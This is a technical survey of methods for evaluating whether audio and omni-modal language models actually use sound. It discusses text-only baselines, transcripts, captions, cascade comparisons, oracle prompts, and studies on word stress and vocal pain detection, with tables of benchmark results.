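| Independent steps | 36 | 60 | 60 | 100 | +16 |

In "Separate costs", the image lowers the score by 10 points, the spoken instruction lowers it by 5, and the two together lower it by 15. In "Extra cost together", an experimenter who starts from All-to-T and changes one input at a time sees the same drops of 10 and 5, but changing both inputs lowers the score by 40. An experimenter who starts from Original finds that writing out the instruction raises the score by 30 points and replacing the image raises it by 35, which adds up to more than the 40 points available.

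The "Either one is enough" case is misleading in the opposite way. Replacing either the speech or the image in Original with text gains only five points, so neither seems to matter much, but replacing both gains 40. MiniCPM-o's speech rate resembles this case, since it drops with either a spoken instruction or an image. Difficulty with mixed forms of input would produce the same result, because All-to-T is the only version that is entirely text. A failure to combine inputs therefore need not show up as a negative interaction, even though one might expect Original to suffer most.

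The interaction in the last row can appear even if a model has no special difficulty with combinations. Suppose a model understands 60% of spoken instructions, 60% of images and everything in writing, and succeeds only if it understands both inputs. If the two kinds of error are independent, it succeeds on 36% of the original items (60% of 60%). The interaction is +16 only because the formula adds and subtracts scores, while the success rates for the two inputs multiply. Comparing ratios removes the interaction, since 36/60 equals 60/100. With a multiple-choice score, the experimenter would first have to allow for correct guesses.

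There is some evidence that scores on combined tasks do behave like products. *UNO-Bench* (2025) compares omni-modal models' scores on audio tasks, on visual tasks and on multiple-choice tasks that require both. With scores written as fractions of 1, the best fit was:

combined score ≈ 1.03 × (audio score × visual score)^2.19 + 0.24

The formula's final constant is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The formula describes differences between models on separate sets of questions, so it does not show that the steps are independent within any one model. It is still a good reason to check ratios before treating an interaction as a failure of integration. Limits on the score can also produce an interaction. If an image alone brings a model down to chance, a spoken instruction can hardly lower the score further, so the interaction becomes positive.

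One way to avoid depending on the starting point is to average each effect over both settings of the other input. In "Extra cost together", writing out the instruction gains 30 points with an image and 5 with keywords, an average of 17.5. Replacing the image gains 35 and 10, an average of 22.5. The two averages add up to the total gain of 40 points, and the interaction shows how far the individual effects are from these averages.

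Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, use the same kind of average to find out which input determines an answer. They take two clips with different answers to a question such as "Is there a cello sound?" and test all four combinations of image and audio, without converting either to text. Swapping the images should have no effect on the answer to a question about sound. But in the models they tested, before retraining, it changed the preference between the two answers about as much as swapping the audio did.

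This kind of shortcut is hard to detect by removing one input from a natural clip. If a cello is both visible and audible, a model can lose either input and still answer "yes". Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, call such information redundant. They call information synergistic if it is available only from both inputs together, such as whether the person on screen is the one speaking. Removing one input at a time makes redundant inputs look unimportant and each of two synergistic inputs look responsible for the whole result.

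### Reading a pattern of scores

Most patterns have several possible explanations, and adding one more condition can often distinguish between them. "High" and "low" in the table are relative to chance or another suitable baseline.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaking:** Oracle low | The model can't produce the sound; its voice is fixed; the scoring misses the change | Have people label the output; supply a reference recording of the desired voice |
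| **Speaking:** Oracle high, All-to-T low | The model doesn't infer the value; it infers the value but doesn't act on it; the oracle wording is more forceful | Have the model name the right delivery before it speaks; use a milder oracle request |
| **Speaking:** All-to-T high, Original low | Trouble with speech, with images or with both together; the keywords are simpler than the images | Run S-to-T and I-to-T; replace the keywords with full descriptions of the images |
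| **Speaking:** All-to-T high, the other three versions low | Speech and images each cause trouble; mixed forms cause trouble | Put the instruction, scene description and script into one recording |
| **Listening:** T and A similar, O high | The cue is lost, misjudged or ignored; gains and losses cancel out | Ask the model to name the cue; compare answers item by item |
| **Listening:** A well above T | The model uses the voice; the transcript lacks words or background sounds | Use a synthetic reading of an accurate transcript; use matched-content speech |
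| **Listening:** A below T | The model mishears words; it reasons less well from speech; the voice misleads it | Supply the transcript with the recording; use a neutral synthetic reading |
| **Listening:** A above O | The recording contains useful information beyond the stated value; the oracle wording is unclear | Add the recording to the oracle condition; rewrite the note |
| **Listening:** T, A and O all low | The model can't draw the right conclusion from the value; it doesn't know the rule that the task assumes | State the rule as well as the value |
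| **Listening:** T, A and O all high | The words are enough; the question gives the answer away | Remove the transcript as well; use recordings in which the voice contradicts the words |

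## The text-only reference: how it is built and what it reveals

The gain from a recording, A minus T, depends as much on the text score as on the audio score, and an experimenter can produce the text score in several ways. In an invented example, a woman says "You're leaving tomorrow" with a rising pitch, and the model must decide whether she is asking or telling. The table lists what the model could receive instead of the recording.

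| Replacement | What the model gets | What it loses | What can leak in | What the score tells the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | the question and the options | words, voice, background sound | hints in the wording and options | whether the item needs a recording at all |
| Human transcript | "You're leaving tomorrow?" | voice, background sound | punctuation, notes such as "[laughs]" | whether the correct words are enough |
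| Automatic transcript | "You're leaving to Morrow." | voice, background sound, some words | punctuation, recognition errors | what a cascade would score |
| Audio caption | "A woman asks in surprise whether someone is leaving tomorrow" | whatever the captioner omits | the answer itself, the captioner's mistakes | whether a description of the sound is enough |
| Synthetic reading | a computer voice reading the transcript | the speaker's voice, background sound | the synthesiser's own intonation | whether the original sound adds anything to the spoken words |

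The question mark in the human transcript reveals the answer. It can also spoil the synthetic reading, because a synthesiser may raise its pitch at a question mark.

### Question only

This condition measures the text prior. In natural language inference, where a system judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, systems could reach high accuracy from the hypothesis alone. Visual question answering systems could likewise answer many questions without the picture.

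Some experimenters replace the recording with silence, but *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that silence itself can change a model's answers, so it omits the audio input entirely. A model given no audio may refuse to answer. On *ESCUCHA* (2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, a small text-only Qwen model scored 41%, well above the 23% expected from guessing. Two Gemma-4 models scored 23.8% and 19.5%, but the larger one refused 53% of the items and the smaller one 32%, and each refusal counted as wrong. Their low scores therefore don't show that the questions contain no clues to the answers. Telling models to always pick an option, or counting refusals separately, would avoid this problem.

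The answer options can be a large part of the text prior, because a model may be able to rule out the implausible ones. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) therefore poses questions about long recordings both with four options and in open-ended form.

### How much of a score survives without audio

Foo and colleagues tested eight audio language models on three widely used benchmarks of speech, sound and music. They tested each model with the full recording and with no audio, and also tested its "text backbone", the language model it was built from. The table gives the average accuracies in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the above-chance score that remains without audio.

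| Benchmark | Chance | Text backbone | No audio | Full audio | No audio ÷ full audio | Same, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 45 |
| MMAR | 25.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25.9 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 42 |

The models keep 60% to 72% of their scores without any audio, but these figures include lucky guesses. Guessing alone would retain 36% of the average MMAU score, and DeSTA2.5-Audio keeps 43% of its score on that benchmark even though its no-audio score is only three points above chance. When only the score above chance is counted, the models keep 29% to 45%, which is still a lot for a test of hearing. One MMAU question, which asks for the source of a "moo" sound, can be answered from the text alone.

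Without audio, most of the audio models also outperform their text backbones. Foo and colleagues conclude that audio training strengthens the text prior. Perhaps the models learn which answers are common in questions about sound.

To find out how much of the recording an item requires, the experimenters also cut each one into two to five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. They then sorted the items by the pattern of answers:

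- **Text-solvable** items, which the model answers correctly with and without audio, make up 26.2% to 39.5% of the benchmarks on average.
- **Audio-needed** items, which it answers correctly only with audio, make up 22.2% to 30.4%. Foo and colleagues call such an item "fragment-sufficient" if some piece is enough and "cross-segment" if none is.
- **Audio-harmful** items are those it answers correctly only without audio. Subtracting the text-solvable share from the no-audio score puts them at about 5% of MMAU and 8% of MMAR.
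- **Unsolvable** items are those it gets wrong either way.

Only 3.0% to 4.2% of the audio-needed items were cross-segment, or about 1% of all items. The criterion lowers that figure because an item counts as fragment-sufficient if the model answers correctly from any one piece. With five pieces and four options, independent guesses would include at least one correct answer 76% of the time. A model's guesses about the same question are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but some items that need the whole recording must have been classified as fragment-sufficient.

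Of the multiple-choice categories, speech depended most on the recording. On MMAU, accuracy on speech questions fell from 67.2% to 39.5% without audio. This doesn't show that the models used the voice, since removing the recording also removes the words, and a cascade could lose just as much. Three models also did substantially worse without the recordings on *MedMosaic* (2026), a medical audio benchmark. That drop shows that the items need audio, but not whether the spoken items need the voice or only the words.

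### Transcripts

A transcript keeps the words, so it is the usual basis for T. An automatic transcript also contains the recogniser's mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from noisy recordings of commands. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", so the cascade chose the wrong object and action, whereas the audio language model could often recover the intended command despite such errors. In another command, the audio model wrote "rock" where the speaker had said "rap", which a cascade can get right if its transcript is correct. Both kinds of error affect A minus T.

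The choice of text can have a very large effect. In *AU-Harness*, Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-Omni on spoken versions of text benchmarks. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 87.6 with the original text, 79.7 with Whisper's transcripts and 30.1 with its own transcripts. It scored 80.4 directly from the audio, so using audio would appear to lower the score by about seven points, barely change it or raise it by about fifty, depending on which text it is compared with.

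Punctuation can also leak information from the audio into the transcript, though less obviously. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR for Punctuation Prediction and Topic Modeling* (2023) compared Whisper's punctuation of recorded life histories with a reference. Whisper reproduced 65% of the question marks but only 3% of the exclamation marks. An automatic transcript may therefore reveal a rising intonation in one item and not in the next. Some question marks can be predicted from the words alone, as in "Are you leaving tomorrow?" An experimenter testing intonation should remove the final punctuation from every transcript, or run the items with and without it to measure how much it reveals.

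### Captions and synthetic readings

Transcripts are of little use for sounds other than speech, such as a dog barking. If the recordings contain such sounds, the experimenter can use captions that describe what a listener would hear. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of text, with Gemini 2.5 Pro answering the questions each time. The scores are percentages.

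| Text given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMAU sound | MMAU music | MMAU speech | MMAR speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcript | 52.6 | 53.6 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Omni-Captioner's caption | 70.0 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Gemini's own caption | 68.8 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 |

Captions help a lot on sound and music questions. On speech questions they range from slightly worse than a transcript to four points better, which suggests many of these questions are about the words. The 52.6% on sound questions must come largely from the text prior, because a speech recogniser provides little information about most sounds.

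Lu and colleagues ask for captions that cover speaking style as well as content. If a caption describes the speaker as sounding angry and the question is about her emotion, the caption contains the target value, so the item is an oracle condition. If the captioner mistakes anger for excitement, the language model receives a false statement. A set of captions can therefore include all-to-text items, oracle items and misleading ones, and the experimenter has to check each caption for the target value before using the score as T.

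A caption also depends on how well the model that wrote it perceives audio. With Gemini's captions, the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 62.0% on MMAR, above two audio models that received the recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 (58.6%) and Qwen2.5-Omni (56.7%). Lu and colleagues suggest that the audio models lose details that a good captioner would put into words. That may be true, but the comparison also reflects the difference between Gemini's audio perception and that of much smaller models.

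Synthetic readings avoid the switch from speech to text, but the choice of voice can affect the score. Peng and colleagues have a female and a male voice read every transcript and average the two scores. A model that judges the speaker's sex from the synthetic voice is then right half the time, as it would be by guessing. They also transcribe the readings to check that the words were preserved, and find an error rate of 1.4%.

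An expressive synthesiser would be a poor choice for this purpose. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one that adapts timbre, tone and emotion to the text, which does no harm in a benchmark of spoken reasoning problems. But in an emotion test, it might read "I am so happy" in a happy voice, and the reference would then contain the cue it is supposed to remove. A flat voice can mislead in the other direction if the model treats it as evidence that the speaker is calm.

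### A ceiling for words, a floor for the voice

If a question is only about the words, an accurate transcript contains everything the model needs. The text score is then an upper limit for the audio score, and the gap between them shows how much the model loses by receiving the words as sound. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni scored 77.3 from text but only 46.4 from speech. It scored 72.0 from its own transcripts, so it had recognised most of the words well enough to solve the problems, and its difficulty was mainly in reasoning directly from the audio. Having a model answer from its own transcript is an easy way to separate recognition errors from problems with reasoning over audio.

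This interpretation only works if the ceiling comes from the same model. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 74.8% of competition mathematics problems in writing, while GPT-realtime, from the same company, solved 6.1% by voice. They chose the strongest text model as an upper bound, so the gap includes all the differences between a slow reasoning model and a fast conversational one.

If the question is about the voice, the text-only score is a floor, because a model that uses the voice well should do better than it can from the words alone. On *GlobeAudio*, whose questions often require more than the words, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.7% with the recordings and 72.0% with Whisper's transcripts. Some of that 10.7-point difference may come from misrecognised words. The difference was 15.3 points in Bengali and 8.5 in English, and Whisper probably makes more recognition errors in Bengali,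 which has far less training material.

Both bounds are approximate. A confusing voice can make a model score below the floor, and Qwen3-Omni scored half a point higher on GSM8K with Whisper's transcripts than with the original text. It can also be unclear which bound applies. Peng and colleagues dropped one "stress detection" task because its answers were the dictionary stress of isolated words, which can usually be worked out from spelling. Gemini got 92.5% of 40 items right from the transcript alone.

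### The same language model with and without sound

A cascade is the automatic-transcript condition run as a complete system. If the cascade and the audio model use different language models, their answers may differ because of how they reason rather than how they process the audio. Billa therefore paired Whisper with the language model inside each open audio model he tested: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio.

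Billa's acoustic surplus, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), indicates when the two systems should behave alike. (A and T here are the recording and its transcript, not scores.) The recogniser computes the transcript from the recording, so the transcript contains nothing about the answer that the recording lacks. The information in the recording then splits into two parts:

I(A; Y) = I(T; Y) + I(A; Y | T)

The surplus is the last term, the information that the recording still provides to someone who has read the transcript. It can't be negative, and it includes information about words the recogniser got wrong as well as information in the voice. Noise can therefore raise the surplus even in a task where tone doesn't matter.

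According to the cascade equivalence hypothesis, when the surplus is close to zero, an audio model and its matched cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Billa measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means two systems always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict.

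| Task | Does the transcript suffice? | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | yes | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment of a review | yes | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in TV dialogue | no | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in TV clips | no | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox behaves much like its cascade when the words alone are enough for the task. When both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The transcription was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those mistakes came from the language model. Agreement also depends on matching the cascade's language model to Ultravox's. On a test of commonsense questions, Ultravox's kappa was 0.78 with the matched cascade but 0.65 with one built on another language model.

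Qwen2-Audio agrees less with its cascade, but that doesn't mean it makes better use of the voice. Its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it evidently worked differently from the cascade without working well. Its lower agreement on sentiment also shows that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Even if the surplus is zero, meaning that the sound adds nothing, two systems with the same information can make different mistakes.

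Billa also erased the directions in the models' activations that predict the text, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on every task. He concludes that the models need an internal text representation. But random answers to the sentiment questions would be right about half the time, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers, and the erasure may have damaged more than that representation. In a more specific test, Billa decoded words from Ultravox's last layer and gave them to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, this copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (κ = 0.94), although only about a third of the decoded tokens appeared in the real transcript. On sentiment, the agreement was just 0.14. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but sentiment can depend on a "not" that the decoding missed.

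With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa's strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on the tasks where words suffice. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from two points ahead of this cascade to 5.6 points behind. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that noise favored the audio model instead. Qwen2.5-Omni beat a cascade with roughly the same language model at every noise level, and its lead was larger under severe noise. The studies differ in language, task and audio model, so neither result supports a general rule about noise. Both concern how well a system recovers words, not whether it detects tone.

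Matching a cascade is a shortcoming only where the voice should change the answer. If someone asks in a clear voice when a shop opens, the ideal assistant answers from the words, as a good cascade does, and an answer that changed with the caller's tone would be worse. Billa argues that a cascade may then be the better product, since it is cheaper and its parts can be upgraded separately. That is a reason to choose another design, but it isn't evidence that the audio model failed to use the audio. The voice should matter for recognizing emotion in TV dialogue, yet Ultravox scored 39.8% and Qwen2-Audio 43.6% on that task, while Billa's strongest cascade reached 51.8% from the transcript alone.

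### Five inputs, 92 tasks

Peng and colleagues applied text-based references to 13,707 items from six benchmarks, with 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each item has five versions, labeled with different letters from those used for listening tasks above. Here, **O is the original recording, not an oracle**, and the study has no oracle condition.

| Letter | Input, in addition to the question and options |
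|---|---|
| N | nothing |
| A | Whisper's transcript |
| T | synthetic readings of the transcript |
| O | the original recording |
| AO | the transcript and the original recording |

In this notation, the two gains compared earlier are S = O − T and H = AO − A. The study needs both because the synthetic voice can distort only S, and trouble combining text with sound can distort only H. Both gains rely on the same Whisper transcript, so a word that Whisper missed can inflate both.

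Of the 92 tasks, 36 are lexical, meaning the words alone are usually enough to answer them. Another 30 concern an attribute of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion, and 12 concern structure within the recording, such as which word is stressed. The remaining 14 are mixed, and the averages exclude them.

With the original recordings, Gemini scored 75.3% on attribute tasks and 75.4% on structure tasks, while the open models averaged 46.7% and 33.5%. Because O = T + S, each gap is the sum of a difference in T and a difference in S. On structure tasks, Gemini's larger recording gain (S) accounts for 23.3 of the 41.9 points, and its higher score on the synthetic readings (T), 49.0% against 30.4%, accounts for the other 18.6. On lexical tasks, Gemini led by 13.3 points with almost no recording gain, so its advantage there comes from its language model. A synthetic voice also has stresses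 and pauses, and where the original speaker stressed the obvious word, the synthesiser may have done the same. In such cases, S underestimates how much a model uses the sound.

The open models' small gains could mean that the acoustic information never reaches the language model. Peng and colleagues tested this with linear probes in Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe at Gemma's fourth layer identified which of two segments had the higher pitch with 97.9% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. In Qwen, the figures were 88.0% and 54.3%. Many cues became harder to read in later layers, from layer 10 to 25 in Gemma and from layer 2 to 11 in Qwen. The comparison favours the probes because, unlike the models, they trained on labelled examples and, for structure tasks, received the segment boundaries.

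The experimenters then tried to repair the models. They trained LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights, in those layers on about 104,000 questions about sound. To protect the models' understanding of words, they added 16,000 questions about content and penalised any change in the answers:

loss = error on the questions about sound + 16 × KL(original model ‖ trained model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities on the content questions have moved from the original ones. The table gives accuracy in percent and S in percentage points.

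| Model | Lexical accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Attribute S | Structure accuracy | Structure S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, before | 78.3 | 34.7 | −0.4 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-4 12B, after | 79.1 | 53.6 | 12.6 | 66.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before | 83.4 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after | 83.7 | 69.5 | 30.3 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 75.3 | 27.7 | 75.4 | 26.4 |

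After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than Gemini on structure tasks. The synthetic readings help explain why. Scores on the readings rose by one to seven points, while scores on the recordings rose by 13 to 44. If the training had taught the models only the format of the questions, both should have risen by about the same amount. H also increased after training. Lexical accuracy would have suffered without the penalty. It fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen when the experimenters left out the content questions.

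In three of four cases, the adapter kept most of its improvement when the experimenters switched it on only for the part of the input that represents sound. In Gemma, it kept 57% of the improvement on structure tasks and 76% on attribute tasks. In Qwen, it kept 68% on attribute tasks but only 33% on structure tasks, about as much as when it acted only on the text.

It is less clear how far the repair extends beyond the trained question formats. The training shared no recordings with the evaluation, but it used the same question formats as 34 of the evaluated tasks. On seven tasks without a matching format, which covered emotion and sarcasm in conversation, average accuracy rose by 4.3 points in Qwen and fell by 4.1 in Gemma. A separate Gemma model trained without questions about gender or word stress still improved on both, and its increase in S was about 60% of that from full training. It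 may have learned some of the same skills from pitch comparisons and questions about a speaker's age, whereas recognizing sarcasm in a conversation requires weighing the voice against the words.

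## The oracle condition: stating the value outright

When an oracle prompt states the target value, the difficulty of the model's remaining task depends on how the experimenter states the value and what the question asks. The model may only need to copy a word, or it may need to decide from eight acoustic measurements whether a speaker is in pain.

### Commands, labels, marked words and measurements

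Experimenters have written the value down in four main ways. The numbers in the last row are invented.

| Form | Example | What the model no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Read the script as fast as possible" | work out which delivery suits the situation | produce that delivery |
| Label | "(said angrily)" | hear the cue and assign it to a category | draw a conclusion from the category, if the question requires one |
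| Marked words | "The speaker stressed: she" | hear which word stands out | work out what the stress implies |
| Measured values | "Pitch level: 31.2; loudness level: 0.84" | measure the sound | interpret the numbers, then answer |

Commands are used in speaking tasks such as OmniACBench, and the other three forms in listening tasks. When "she" is stressed in "I didn't say she stole the money", a listener has to hear which word is stressed and then infer that somebody else is the thief. A model given pitch and loudness values for each word would still have to do most of this work, while a model given the sentence with "she" marked would only have to make the inference. Oracle scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare if one supplied measurements and the other a category.

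The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the recording. The standard oracle condition leaves it out, so a text-only model can take the test too. But this makes two changes to the original task, adding the value and removing the sound. A variant avoids the second change by keeping the recording. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* reports similar results from a text-only oracle and from a repeat in the audio-based format of its main task, but the choice made a large difference in a study of pain described below.

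### When the prompt contains the answer

Peng and Nuchged use recordings of speakers reading sentences such as "He is on the lilo" once as a statement and once as a question. In their reference condition, the model receives the transcript with a written cue such as "(asking a question)" and must then label the utterance as a question or a statement. A model can get this right by repeating the cue, even if it can't interpret intonation.

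The difference between the oracle and transcript-only scores isn't very informative in such a test, because the test's design makes it large. The words are the same in both readings, so the transcript-only score can't be much better than chance, and any model that copies reliably will score close to 100% in the oracle condition.

Copying is still a useful check on the test itself. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "question" only when the written cue told it to, which shows that it can follow the prompt and give that answer, so its failure with the recordings must have another cause. If a model can't copy the value, the experimenter should look for a fault in the prompt or the scoring before concluding anything about whether the model uses the audio.

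The same label can test reasoning if the question asks for something other than the label's value. Suppose a caller responds to an offer with "That's fine" and the transcript adds "(said angrily)". Asking which emotion the caller showed only tests whether the model can copy the label, but asking whether the caller has accepted the offer requires it to combine the anger with the words and conclude that "fine" probably doesn't mean yes. You can tell the two kinds of question apart by covering the caller's words and checking whether the label alone gives the answer.

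### StressTest: the stress is given, the meaning is not

StressTest comes close to cleanly separating the value from the answer. Yosha and colleagues collected 101 sentences whose meaning changes with the stress, and a professional actor recorded each with two or three stress patterns, for 218 recordings in total. For each recording, the model chooses between two interpretations. On the 85 sentences with exactly two readings, a model given only the words and answering consistently would get one of the two recordings right, so the transcript-only score is 50% by design.

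The oracle prompt contains the sentence, a list of the stressed words and a question about what the speaker most likely meant. The model still has to infer from "The speaker stressed: she" that somebody else stole the money. Some items may give away the answer, though. If the stressed word is "book" and only one option mentions books, a model could choose it by matching the words, without understanding stress. A run with the stressed words and the options but no sentence would show how often this works.

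| System | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | transcript and stress labels | 86.2 |
| WhiStress followed by gpt-4o | recording, converted to transcript and stress labels | 83.4 |
| gpt-4o-audio | recording | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | recording | 77.5 |
| StresSLM | recording | 86.2 |
| Human listeners | recording | 92.6 |

WhiStress transcribes speech and marks the stressed words, so this cascade passes on more than an ordinary transcript. It scores only 2.8 points lower than with the true labels, so software can evidently extract most of the stress information from the recordings. The human figure comes from 100 of the recordings with three listeners each, whose majority answer was right 96.0% of the time.

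The 17.4-point gap between gpt-4o and gpt-4o-audio is suggestive, but one model may reason better than the other. An appendix to the study removes most of this doubt by giving the audio models the labels along with the recording.

| Model | Recording only | Recording and labels | Recording, labels and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| gpt-4o-audio | 68.8 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
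| Qwen3-Omni | 64.6 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
| SALMONN | 55.9 | 66.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.2 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 52.2 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49.5 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| StresSLM | 86.2 | 78.8 | 83.4 |

With the labels and transcript, gpt-4o-audio does about as well as gpt-4o. It can reason about stress but cannot reliably detect it from the sound. The transcript accounts for only 3.2 of the 18.3 points the model gains, so misheard words are a small part of the problem.

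A separate task, in which the models see the transcript and name the stressed words, supports the same conclusion. Gemini found 74.9% of the stressed words, but only 35.9% of the words it named were stressed. For gpt-4o-audio, the figures were 79.7% and 32.4%. Both models name far too many words, and Yosha and colleagues attribute Gemini's 20-point gap to this. They also suggest that the two answer options help Gemini guess which word to listen for, which would explain why it interprets the sentences better than it identifies stressed words.

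Phi-4-multimodal stays near chance even when it is given the stress labels and transcript as text. Its score from the recording therefore doesn't show whether it detected the stress, because it couldn't have used that information. LLaMA-Omni also scores at chance from the recording, but it gains 20 points from the labels and transcript, so its audio processing is the first place to look for the fault.

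StresSLM is a version of Qwen2-Audio that Yosha and colleagues fine-tuned on about 17,000 training examples built from synthetic speech. It scores 86.2% from the recording, 33 points above the original model's score and almost 26 points above the original model's score when given the labels. Training can therefore raise a model above its earlier oracle score, which reflects how well the model reasoned when it was tested. Here, training taught the model both to detect stress and to interpret it.

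The labels even lowered StresSLM's score, by six recordings out of 218 with the transcript and by 16 without it. The model was trained on prompts that required it to work out the stressed words, so listing them in the prompt may have made its answers worse. That can't fully explain the drop, because the labels and transcript raised its score from 87.6% to 92.5% on StressPresso, a companion set of 202 recordings by four speakers.

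### Pain in the voice

Marking the stressed word gives the model most of what it would otherwise have to hear in the audio. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, instead supply only measurements and leave the model to interpret them. Their recordings come from TAME-Pain, a collection in which volunteers read neutral sentences aloud and spoke pain ratings from 1 to 10 while holding one hand in water at 0 to 4 °C, or in warm water for comparison. The study uses 3,802 neutral sentences and 856 spoken ratings from 51 speakers, and counts a rating of 4 or more as pain.

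On the neutral sentences, where only the voice could indicate pain, all seven models performed at about chance, with a balanced accuracy between 48.1% and 50.2% (chance is 50%). On the spoken ratings, they scored between 89.1% and 99.7%. The prompt states which ratings count as pain, so a model that recognizes the word "six" has little left to work out. The spoken rating is in effect an oracle delivered as audio, and it gives away the answer just as a written label does. The high scores do show that the models can process the recordings and follow the instructions.

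Giving the models more context didn't help. Li and colleagues gave them two recordings of the same speaker reading the same sentence, one with pain and one without, and asked which was which. The scores ranged from 40.9% to 52.4%. With twenty labelled examples from the same speaker, the best model scored 54.0%. The errors were systematic. Most models answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence, and gpt-realtime picked the second recording in all 208 paired questions.

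On single sentences, gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85.0% of the painless recordings, compared with 6.3% when given only the transcripts. The sound clearly affected its answers, but they were no more accurate than guesses. A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that a model used the relevant cue in the audio.

**The recordings contain evidence of pain.** Of 88 standard acoustic measurements, 34 varied with the speakers' pain ratings, loudness most strongly. A classifier trained on all 88 reached 65.7%. A small neural network probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached 74.1% on speakers who were not in the probe's training data. A linear probe, which is less flexible, reached 68.8% at the same layer.

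Both probes read the first block of the audio encoder, where the signal is still close to the original sound, so their success is better evidence about the recordings than about what reaches the language model. Deeper in the network, accuracy fell steadily for the neutral sentences but rose to nearly 100% within the encoder for the spoken ratings. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this pattern to training for transcription. The probe results also provide a reference point for the models' scores, since even a classifier trained for this purpose is wrong about a quarter of the time.

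**Some models can detect the cues when the cues are large enough.** The experimenters altered one property at a time in 100 recordings, for example raising and lowering the pitch by eight semitones or the volume by 20 decibels, and asked which version was higher or louder. Three human listeners were right 98.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on pitch, 96% on loudness, 93% on brightness of sound and 87% on variation in pitch. Qwen3-Omni did well on the first three. Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and both gpt-realtime models stayed close to chance on nearly everything, even though a simple regression could recover much of the pitch information from Qwen2.5-Omni's last layers.

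Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38% on variation in loudness, and Qwen3-Omni scored 36%. Both scores are too far below 50% to be guesses, so the models must have detected some difference and interpreted it backwards.

Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger models detect most cues but don't use them to infer pain. The size of the alterations weakens this conclusion. The two versions differed by about 16 times a speaker's normal variation in pitch and 31 times the normal variation in loudness. The changes that accompany pain are tiny by comparison, and a model that detects a 40-decibel difference may still miss them. A test with natural-sized differences would show whether the models fail to detect the cues or fail to connect them with pain.

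**Written measurements help on the paired task.** Finally, the experimenters added eight defined measurements of each recording to the prompt. The prompt doesn't mention that pain tends to make a voice louder and higher, so the model has to supply that knowledge. The table gives balanced accuracy for the paired task.

| Model | Recordings | Recordings and measurements | Measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
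| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.4 | 82.2 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.9 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| gpt-realtime-mini | 48.6 | 66.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.9 | 69.7 | 76.9 |
| gpt-realtime | 50.0 | 53.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.5 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 49.0 | 68.3 | – |

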